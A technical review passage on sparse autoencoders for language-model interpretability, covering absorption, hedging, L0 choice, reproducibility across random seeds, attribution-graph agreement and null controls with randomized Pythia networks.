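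Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if none of the main latents for its letter fire and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect when ablated. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, the rate was higher with about 65,000 latents than with about 16,000, and higher at lower L0. Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. The rate probably misses many cases, since it ignores absorption shared among several latents and cases where the main latent still fires weakly. But it depends on hand-picked thresholds, covers only one spelling task, and doesn't work after layer 17, when the letter information has moved to another token.

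Absorption makes old labels unreliable when the dictionary widens. The passages that activate the S latent most strongly would still all contain words starting with S, so a researcher who looked only at those would not notice the S words on which it fails to fire.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when correlated features outnumber latents, training mixes the features. Its simplest example has one latent and two features, which have magnitude 1 and perpendicular directions. Feature 1 is present 25% of the time, and feature 2 is present in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise.

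Ideally the latent would point along feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Suppose instead that it tilts towards feature 2 by an angle $\varphi$, and that the encoder and decoder use the same direction. The squared error is smallest when

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\,p_{\text{both}}}{p_{\text{1 only}}} = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5,$$

which gives a tilt of about 13 degrees. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. At this angle the latent's component along feature 2 is 24% of its component along feature 1, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues found in a trained dictionary. When the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of feature 2 instead. In both cases a stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

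One way to measure hedging in a language model is to add 64 latents to a trained dictionary and train it further alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, their decoder directions should shift along the new ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these shifts were much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but they exceeded the level expected from random directions even at 65,536, the largest width tested. The measure records the size of the shift but not its sign, so an old latent that gained part of a new direction would also count.

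In one example, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. As expected, existing latents lost some of their component along the new direction. The one that lost the most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

It is hard to choose a dictionary width that avoids both hedging and absorption. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption, but its inner groups of latents are effectively narrow dictionaries, so they hedge more. Giving less weight to the inner groups improved several benchmark scores, though neither problem disappeared.

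### When L0 is wrong for the data

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of the latents can fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained dictionaries of 50 latents. With an L0 of 11, training recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and with an L0 of 18, some did.

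At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. Mixing reduces error because a latent that fires for one feature can also write part of the features that tend to accompany it. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would therefore reject the correct one. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully repair a dictionary that had started with too low an L0, but lowering it from 20 worked.

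Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when latents share parts of the same features. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents as input also did best at an L0 near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their latents may also mix features.

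But the best L0 depends on the test. The single latents that Chanin and colleagues matched to first letters had their highest F1 scores at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second. Those dictionaries used a different design, and the task was narrow, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat 200 as the number of features active in the model. The right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. In the example with colours and shapes, it falls from 2 to 1 when the dictionary grows from six latents to nine.

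### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

Dorrell derives both splitting and absorption from one condition on optimal dictionaries, for the L1 problem with an ideal encoder. The condition concerns two latents whose decoder directions have cosine $c$. The second latent's values are shifted to have mean zero, then rescaled so that being off corresponds to −1. The dictionary can be optimal only if $-c$ lies within the range of these rescaled values on the tokens where the first latent is off.

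Two independent, rarely active latents easily satisfy this condition. When the first is off, the second is sometimes off, at −1, and sometimes on, well above 1, so any cosine $c$ is allowed. But suppose the first latent represents dogs and the second represents labradors, and the second fires only when the first does. When the dog latent is off, the range contains only −1, so $c$ must equal 1. The two latents would then need the same direction, so an optimal dictionary can't have distinct latents for dogs and labradors.

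Splitting avoids the problem by replacing the "dog" latent with one for each breed. Absorption avoids it by keeping the "dog" latent but making it fire only on dogs other than labradors. Either way, the latents become mutually exclusive. A related effect, hedging, occurs when the dictionary leaves a feature out. If it has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the "dog" direction has to include some of the labrador direction.

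A network could therefore represent "dog" and "labrador" along two separate directions, and an optimal dictionary would still not show them as a general latent and a specific one that fire together. Dorrell checked the condition on about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs on text from the training corpus, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The check is lenient because it depends on the range of values, which a single unusual token can widen. Still, the results fit the idea that training removes such hierarchies from the dictionary for the data it has seen.

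The theory also predicts that splitting need not stop when the number of latents reaches the number of features. If two latents with different directions fire on one token, a single latent pointing along their sum can produce the same vector with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary can have a separate one for every data point, except that points on the same ray from the bias can share a latent and points close enough to the bias can be ignored. Splitting may stop much earlier in real dictionaries, because an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't isolate every data point.

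### Whether splits follow distinctions in the network

None of this shows that a particular split is spurious. A language model could well make different predictions after digits than after letters in base64 text, and representing them differently would then be useful. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They don't consider this split necessarily a problem, because the two latents are easy to identify and the distinction may be useful. The training objective favours splits whether or not the network makes the distinction, so finding a split is weak evidence about whether it does.

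Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features. A merged latent would then describe the network correctly. Merged latents count as errors in the toy experiments because the researchers chose the features in advance.

Firing patterns alone can't show that one latent is a more specific version of another. A common test treats one latent as the parent of a more specific one if the specific one fires only when the parent does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" passed this test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fired weakly on those words. A dense latent active on 20% of tokens passed as the parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe trained to detect when the specific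 latent fires. This removes the false pairs they describe, but it still tests only the activations, not what the network does with them.

To show that the network uses a distinction, a researcher would need to find separate causal effects. For example, ablating the base64 digit latent should change different predictions from ablating the base64 letter latent. The two directions probably share a large component for base64 in general, so the researcher should also intervene on the difference between them, for example by giving both latents their average direction and comparing the effect on predictions with that of an ordinary, same-sized change to the activations. If the predictions barely changed, the network would not be using the distinction in the contexts tested.

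Little evidence of this kind exists. In a GPT-2 task that Shi and colleagues describe, at least ten latents split a position variable that has only two values, and they fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different causal roles. For spelling, ablating the "short" latent suggests that it does not have a separate role, because the effect came through the same S direction that the general latent writes. It may have a separate role in other tasks.

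### Which width comparisons are informative

The number of live latents can be higher or lower than the number of features. Feature splitting and the tiling of a curved feature by many latents can inflate the count, while missing or merged features can reduce it. A wide dictionary can have all of these problems at once. The count also depends on the dictionary's design. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents in every dictionary, Cao and colleagues measured less splitting and absorption with the Matryoshka and Tree designs than with TopK.

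Researchers learn more from comparing widths when they ask what the extra latents add. Stitching latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one can show that the narrower one missed something, but only if the added latents lower the reconstruction error. It isn't enough that the cosine threshold marks them as new. Checking whether they also improve the spliced loss would show whether the missing information matters to the model's predictions. Neither test gives the total number of features, because both only compare one dictionary with another.

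Another way to compare dictionary widths is to count how many known properties from a fixed list each dictionary detects. Splitting one property into several latents does not raise this count. In Simon and colleagues' protein experiment, making the centered dictionary four times as wide raised the count by only 27%.

A comparison across widths should use dictionaries of the same design, each with enough training, and should cover several values of L0. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, L0 rose from 35 to 44 between 768 and 6,144 latents, so some of the fall in error may have come from using more latents per token. Matching L0 at a single value removes this difference, but that value may suit one width and be too low for another. Plotting error against L0 for each width shows whether the wider dictionary's advantage depends on the L0 chosen.

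## Retraining with another seed

A wider dictionary is meant to contain latents that a narrower one lacks, but two dictionaries of the same width, trained with the same settings on the same activations, have no such reason to differ. If a researcher changes only the random seed that sets the starting weights and a latent does not reappear, its direction depended on the run. Retraining is the least demanding test of whether a latent reflects the network or only the run. It requires one more training run, but no labels, list of true features or intervention on the network.

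### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers match them across dictionaries by direction rather than by index. They compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every one in the other, and usually count two latents as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7.

That threshold is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so random directions practically never reach 0.7. But a cosine of 0.7 is also far from a perfect match, since the two directions are 46 degrees apart and projecting one onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length.

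A researcher can match each latent to its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary or require one-to-one pairs, which the Hungarian algorithm finds by maximising the total cosine similarity. The two rules differ when several latents in one dictionary share a nearest counterpart in the other, for example because only one run split a feature. In practice the choice matters little, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where the two rules produced sets of matched latents with an overlap of 97.8%.

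The share of latents that match across seeds can be far lower when their encoder directions must match as well as their decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits and compared three seeds. About 48% of latents had a decoder match with cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared when the encoder and decoder pairings had to agree and both cosines had to exceed 0.7.

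Some researchers report an average cosine instead of a count. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average of 0.80 over one-to-one pairs of latents for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and argue from this that high consistency is attainable. The individual cosines vary widely. In one comparison of two runs, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, while 8% were below 0.34. Song and colleagues also ignore the sign of the cosine, so a latent can be matched with one that points in the opposite direction.

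### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP sublayer in Pythia-160M. Both runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which uses both the encoder and the decoder. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

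The other 70% are not necessarily noise. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the share of a dictionary's latents with no match in any other run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. Some unmatched latents were also easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. The latent's counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on something unrelated. So a single run misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

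A researcher can raise the shared percentage by making the dictionary smaller. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Among live latents, which they define as those whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed alive, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they did not train a small dictionary without the penalty to check.

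### Stable and unstable latents

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that returns half the time from one that nearly always returns, because each latent either has a match or does not. To measure the rate for each latent, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. They chose one run as the anchor and computed for each of its latents

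$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs containing a match for latent } i}{95},$$

where a match is a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The distribution of these rates has two peaks. Many latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

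| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU dictionaries are more stable but reconstruct worse at a similar L0. The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, yet the ReLU dictionary has far fewer unstable latents, so poorer reconstruction cannot be the whole reason. Paulo and Belrose also found that on GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries share more latents across seeds than TopK dictionaries do, even at matched sparsity. A likely explanation is that the L1 penalty distinguishes between codes that TopK treats as equally good, as it did for the latents that share PC1.

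Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK had a higher average cosine than ReLU. They picked the settings that gave the most agreement for each design, and traced the lower ReLU score to a large group of latents that rarely fire. The ranking of designs therefore depends on the network and the training setup.

Width has no consistent effect either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Longer training lowered the unstable share at first, but in the main GPT-2 setting the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

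Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues set $N$ random stable latents or $4N$ random unstable ones to zero. The unstable latents fire less often, but removing four times as many more than compensates, since $4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$. Removing them lowered explained variance only slightly and raised the spliced loss only modestly, whereas removing the stable ones had a much larger effect. A typical unstable latent therefore matters little to the reconstruction. This is compatible with the irreproducible top 50 latents that share PC1, because a random sample would contain few of them.

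Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from latents that recur across runs. They pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest recurrence rates and trained the resulting dictionary for another 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. During this training, some latents moved to directions with lower recurrence rates, which suggests that some unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

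### A plane that returns while its axes do not

A latent can fail to return even though every run has found the same structure. Suppose that part of the activation lies in a plane and points in every direction within it equally often. One run learns three latents with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with nonnegative values. Another run learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which reconstruct the points just as well with the same average L0 and L1 norm. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so the two runs share no latents. Yet for both sets of directions,

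$$\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} d_j d_j^\top = P,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the plane. Both runs have recovered the plane exactly, and only the choice of axes differs.

The match rate depends on the threshold here too. If each run's rotation is random, the angle to the nearest counterpart is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 degrees. All three latents then match in 76% of pairs of runs at a threshold of 0.7, and in 43% at a threshold of 0.9. In the remaining pairs, none match. Such accidental matches are rare in a subspace of many dimensions, so an arbitrary choice of axes there shows up as unstable latents.

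Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen in training. They made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features confined to one plane. Eight features were active at a time. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces.

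In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the decoder directions of unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents fitted those of other runs almost as well. This agrees with the plane example, and with the dense latents that span the same subspace across runs but divide it differently.

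However, the evidence is weaker than the example suggests. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions captures 59% of a typical direction's squared length. Two separate samples of raw activation vectors would also share their main directions. The overlap shows that unstable latents come from the same region of activation space in each run, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of features lies there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that basis choice causes every unstable latent in a real model.

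Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that says when the axes must return. Two dictionaries have to agree, apart from order and scale, if three conditions hold:

1. Different combinations of at most $k$ latents never produce the same activation.
2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ latents.
3. The data contain a large enough set of combinations, which for $n$ latents means $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable examples.

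The three latents in the plane fail to meet the first condition, because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$. Practical dictionaries fail to meet the second, because they leave some reconstruction error. The third requires 940,800 examples for 3 active latents out of 16. However, in a toy test with the same number of total and active latents, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples.

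Surplus latents can also lower agreement between seeds. With 80 true features and 160 latents, Song and colleagues' dictionaries matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with an average of only 0.77. The 0.95 covers the 80 best matches, while the 0.77 covers all 160 latents, including 80 that have no true feature of their own.

### Recurrence without a feature

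SAEs retrained with another seed share the network, the corpus, the SAE design and the loss, and any of these can make a latent reappear. The ultralow density latents that Nanda examined had the same encoder direction in two runs, but that direction probably acts as a bias. Sparsity could likewise produce a latent for blue squares in every run, even if the network has no such feature.

Training runs may share settings that aren't in their reports. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar latents in neighbouring layers could partly reflect the dictionaries' shared starting weights.

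Data order also affects how many latents match between runs. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained six dictionaries that differed in both starting weights and data order, and two more that differed only in data order. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with a matching threshold of 0.9, the six shared about 20% of their latents with each other on average, and the pair shared 30%. Changing only the data order therefore left most latents without a close match. These runs were short, at 200 million activations, and agreement between seeds was still rising when they ended.

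Whether a latent recurs across seeds doesn't show whether the network uses its direction. A stable latent may follow a pattern in the activations that later layers don't use, while an unstable one may represent part of a plane that they do. A researcher has to intervene to find out and, as with dense latents, should ablate the shared subspace rather than a single unstable latent.

### Predicting stability from one run

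If researchers could identify stable latents from the statistics of a single run, they would not have to retrain. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this is possible on TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They trained with three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. They left out latents that matched in only one other run or fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

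Lim and colleagues' classifier predicts whether a latent is stable from six statistics of a single run: firing frequency, average value when active, contribution to reconstruction, length of the encoder direction, encoder bias and neighbor crowding. Crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. They measured the classifier's accuracy by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random stable latent scores higher than a random unstable one.

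| Predictor, at $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All six statistics | 0.869 |
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 |
| Average value when active | 0.780 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Guessing | 0.5 |

Frequency alone is a poor predictor of which latents are stable across seeds, although Song and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for their rarest latents to 0.96 for their most frequent. Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that the stable latents were those in crowded regions. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction, and the latents in a crowded region to vary more between runs.

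Two checks count against the explanation that crowded latents just have more chances to land near some direction in the other run. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, no latent reached the 0.7 threshold, and crowding did not predict which latents came closest. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their values, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. These stable latents are therefore more than arbitrary axes in a shared subspace.

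The classifier ranks latents but doesn't measure how many of them are stable. That share depends heavily on training. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues labelled, it was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. A classifier fitted at the earlier point scored only 0.697 at the later one. Of all latents, 64% were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Dead latents explain only part of the drop at $k = 256$, because although 69% of latents never fired, only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

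The training recipe also matters. In Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries without the weight penalty, trained on the same layer of the same model, fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7.

Someone also has to retrain at least once to provide labels for the classifier. Classifiers fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers fitted on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, the Pythia classifier scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Its score rose to 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads. A report from one training run can therefore help a researcher choose which latents to examine first, but it cannot replace a second run.

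### Agreement on circuits

Researchers often use latents to trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a network computes something. An attribution graph maps the connections between latents. In Li's version, each entry is the change in a latent's pre-activation per unit change in a latent one layer earlier.

By the usual statistics, Li's eight runs looked healthy and almost identical. Each had 16,384 latents per layer, of which at most 3 were dead at any recorded checkpoint. At the end of training, FVU was 0.1090–0.1094 at layer 3 and 0.155–0.156 at layer 4.

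Li then tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's, either by pairing latents one to one or by writing each encoder and decoder direction as a combination of up to 32 directions from the other run. The score is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the original graph's squared size, so a score of 1 means an exact reconstruction.

| What Li compared | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
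|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one pairs | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| First run's active latents, using all latents of the second | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| First run's active latents, using only active latents of the second | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A control that randomly rotated the second run's directions scored 0.13 on the whole graph with combinations, so the 0.57 reflects real agreement. The runs contain much of the same information about connections but divide it among latents differently. Only 20% of decoder directions had a near-copy (a cosine of about 0.9 or more) in the other run.

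The last row is closest to normal practice, because an attribution graph usually includes only the latents active on the token. With $k = 32$, a latent ranked 33rd disappears from the graph even if its counterpart in the other run ranked 32nd. Li added back the tenth of the second run's inactive latents nearest the cutoff, which recovered 73% of the difference between 0.85 and 0.47. Adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. A tenth is about 1,600 latents, roughly fifty times the number active, so the missing connections are spread well below the cutoff.

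Few dead latents and matching FVUs therefore do not guarantee that two runs give the same circuit. Li tested one small model with short training runs, and longer training might improve the agreement. The agreement score also covers all connections at once, so it doesn't show whether two analysts would draw different conclusions about a particular behaviour. To check that, they would have to trace the behaviour separately in each run and test both circuits by intervening on the network.

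## Running null controls

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can agree on a latent even if the network has learned nothing, because the text and the architecture also produce patterns in the activations. A null control repeats the procedure on activations that don't reflect any learning. If a statistic is the same in the control, it is not by itself evidence of learning. Suppose 90% of dictionaries for trained networks reach some interpretability score, and so do 85% of dictionaries for random networks. Reaching that score then raises the odds that the network is trained by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

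Researchers can randomize the network's weights to test whether a statistic depends on what the network has learned. They can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the dictionary, which tests whether the statistic depends on what the dictionary has learned. A third option is to build artificial activations from known features and check whether a dictionary with good scores has found them.

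### Pythia with random weights

In their Pythia experiments, Heap and colleagues compare four versions of each model, plus a noise control. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) and their other weights.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
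| Redrawn throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Each TopK dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, used 32 per token and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues had a language model explain 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, then use each explanation to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

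In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, as explained variance did in many settings, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The random versions scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the dictionaries on a billion tokens, or varying their width, gave similar results.

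The interpretability score also barely changed with dictionary quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. These dictionaries had clearly worse explained variance and spliced loss than those with the usual settings, but about the same interpretability scores.

Spliced loss has no useful meaning for a random network. Researchers often report it as

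$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where the three losses come from replacing the activations with zeros, replacing them with the reconstruction, and leaving them alone. The denominator is large in a trained model, but a random network predicts badly whatever its activations are. With 50,000 possible tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. If a random network's loss were 10.82 intact and 10.85 with zeros, a spliced loss of 10.83 would score 67% and one of 10.81 would score 133%, although all four losses are about as bad as guessing.

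### How many tokens a latent responds to

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones in later layers. Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and computed the share $q_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The latent's token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t.$$

A latent that fires only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. The average entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

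In the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 24 fired on "tasks" and one at layer 20 fired on "Stark", whether the text was about Tony Stark or the town of Starkville. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent at layer 8 fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The automatic explanation of the "Stark" latent described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so an abstract explanation does not show that the latent itself is abstract.

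High entropy alone is not evidence of learning either, since the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Its latents fired on many tokens in no pattern that the explanations captured. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had lower interpretability scores. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. The average score doesn't show this difference because single-token latents are easy to explain and raise the average for random networks.

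Token entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers has an entropy of 0, even though its firing depends on context. A latent that fires equally often on four spellings of the same word has an entropy of 2 bits, but it may detect nothing more abstract than that word.

### Controls that do show a gap

Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. This fits the Pythia results, where the gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models.

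*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The models see only the moves, but they learn to track the board. That gives researchers a list of properties to look for, such as a knight on f3.

Their coverage score is the best F1 score that any latent reaches for each property, averaged over all properties. Their board reconstruction score uses the latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, and measures how well those latents predict the boards in another 1,000. The table gives the best results for the position of every piece.

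| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The control matters here too, because the random network's coverage is not zero, and in Othello it is about half the trained network's. Even a latent that fired on every position would have an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property that holds in a fraction $p$ of positions, or 0.26 at $p = 0.15$. Othello properties hold more often than chess ones, which probably explains part of Othello's higher baseline. An Othello board can have discs on all 64 squares, out of 128 combinations of colour and square, whereas at most 32 of the 768 combinations of chess piece and square can hold at once.

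Heap and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those on chess because of the data. In language, sparse structure corresponds to meaning, but a useful chess concept need not be rare. The measurement probably matters as well. A latent tied to one token cannot track the board, because the latest move doesn't reveal where all the other pieces stand, but such a latent can easily get a high automated interpretability score.

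Results from a protein model support this second explanation. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries on ESM-2 and compared the latents with 433 annotated biological concepts. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5 in the trained network, but none did after they shuffled its weights. The shuffled network still produced hundreds of latents that each tracked a single type of amino acid, the protein equivalent of a token.

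### What a random network preserves

An SAE trained on a random network may be describing it correctly. Suppose the embeddings are already sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. A dictionary that recovers these columns captures real structure in the activations.

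*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also provides evidence that such structure survives, using a method that looks for features directly in a model's raw dimensions, without a dictionary. Over 175 candidate features, three random networks had average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that pass through the random weights. Yet at the stricter AUC cut-off of 0.75, two of the random networks had no detectable features and the third had 11. A random network's average AUC can therefore be well above chance even when few or none of its individual features are detectable.

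Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial sparse data and on Gaussian noise, before and after passing both through a small random network. Dictionaries needed much less activity to reach a given explained variance on the sparse data than on the noise, but this difference was much smaller after the data had passed through the network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in Pythia.

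Dictionaries for trained and randomized networks can differ even when their average scores are similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only slight similarity between dictionaries for the trained Pythia-70M and dictionaries for a randomized version that kept its embeddings.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs well has found the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the data.

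In one version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

The recovery percentages are low partly because recovery counts every feature equally, whereas explained variance gives common features more weight. With these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features produce about 50–59% of all firings, and the dictionaries recovered almost only common features.

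That explanation does not work for the other version, in which all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

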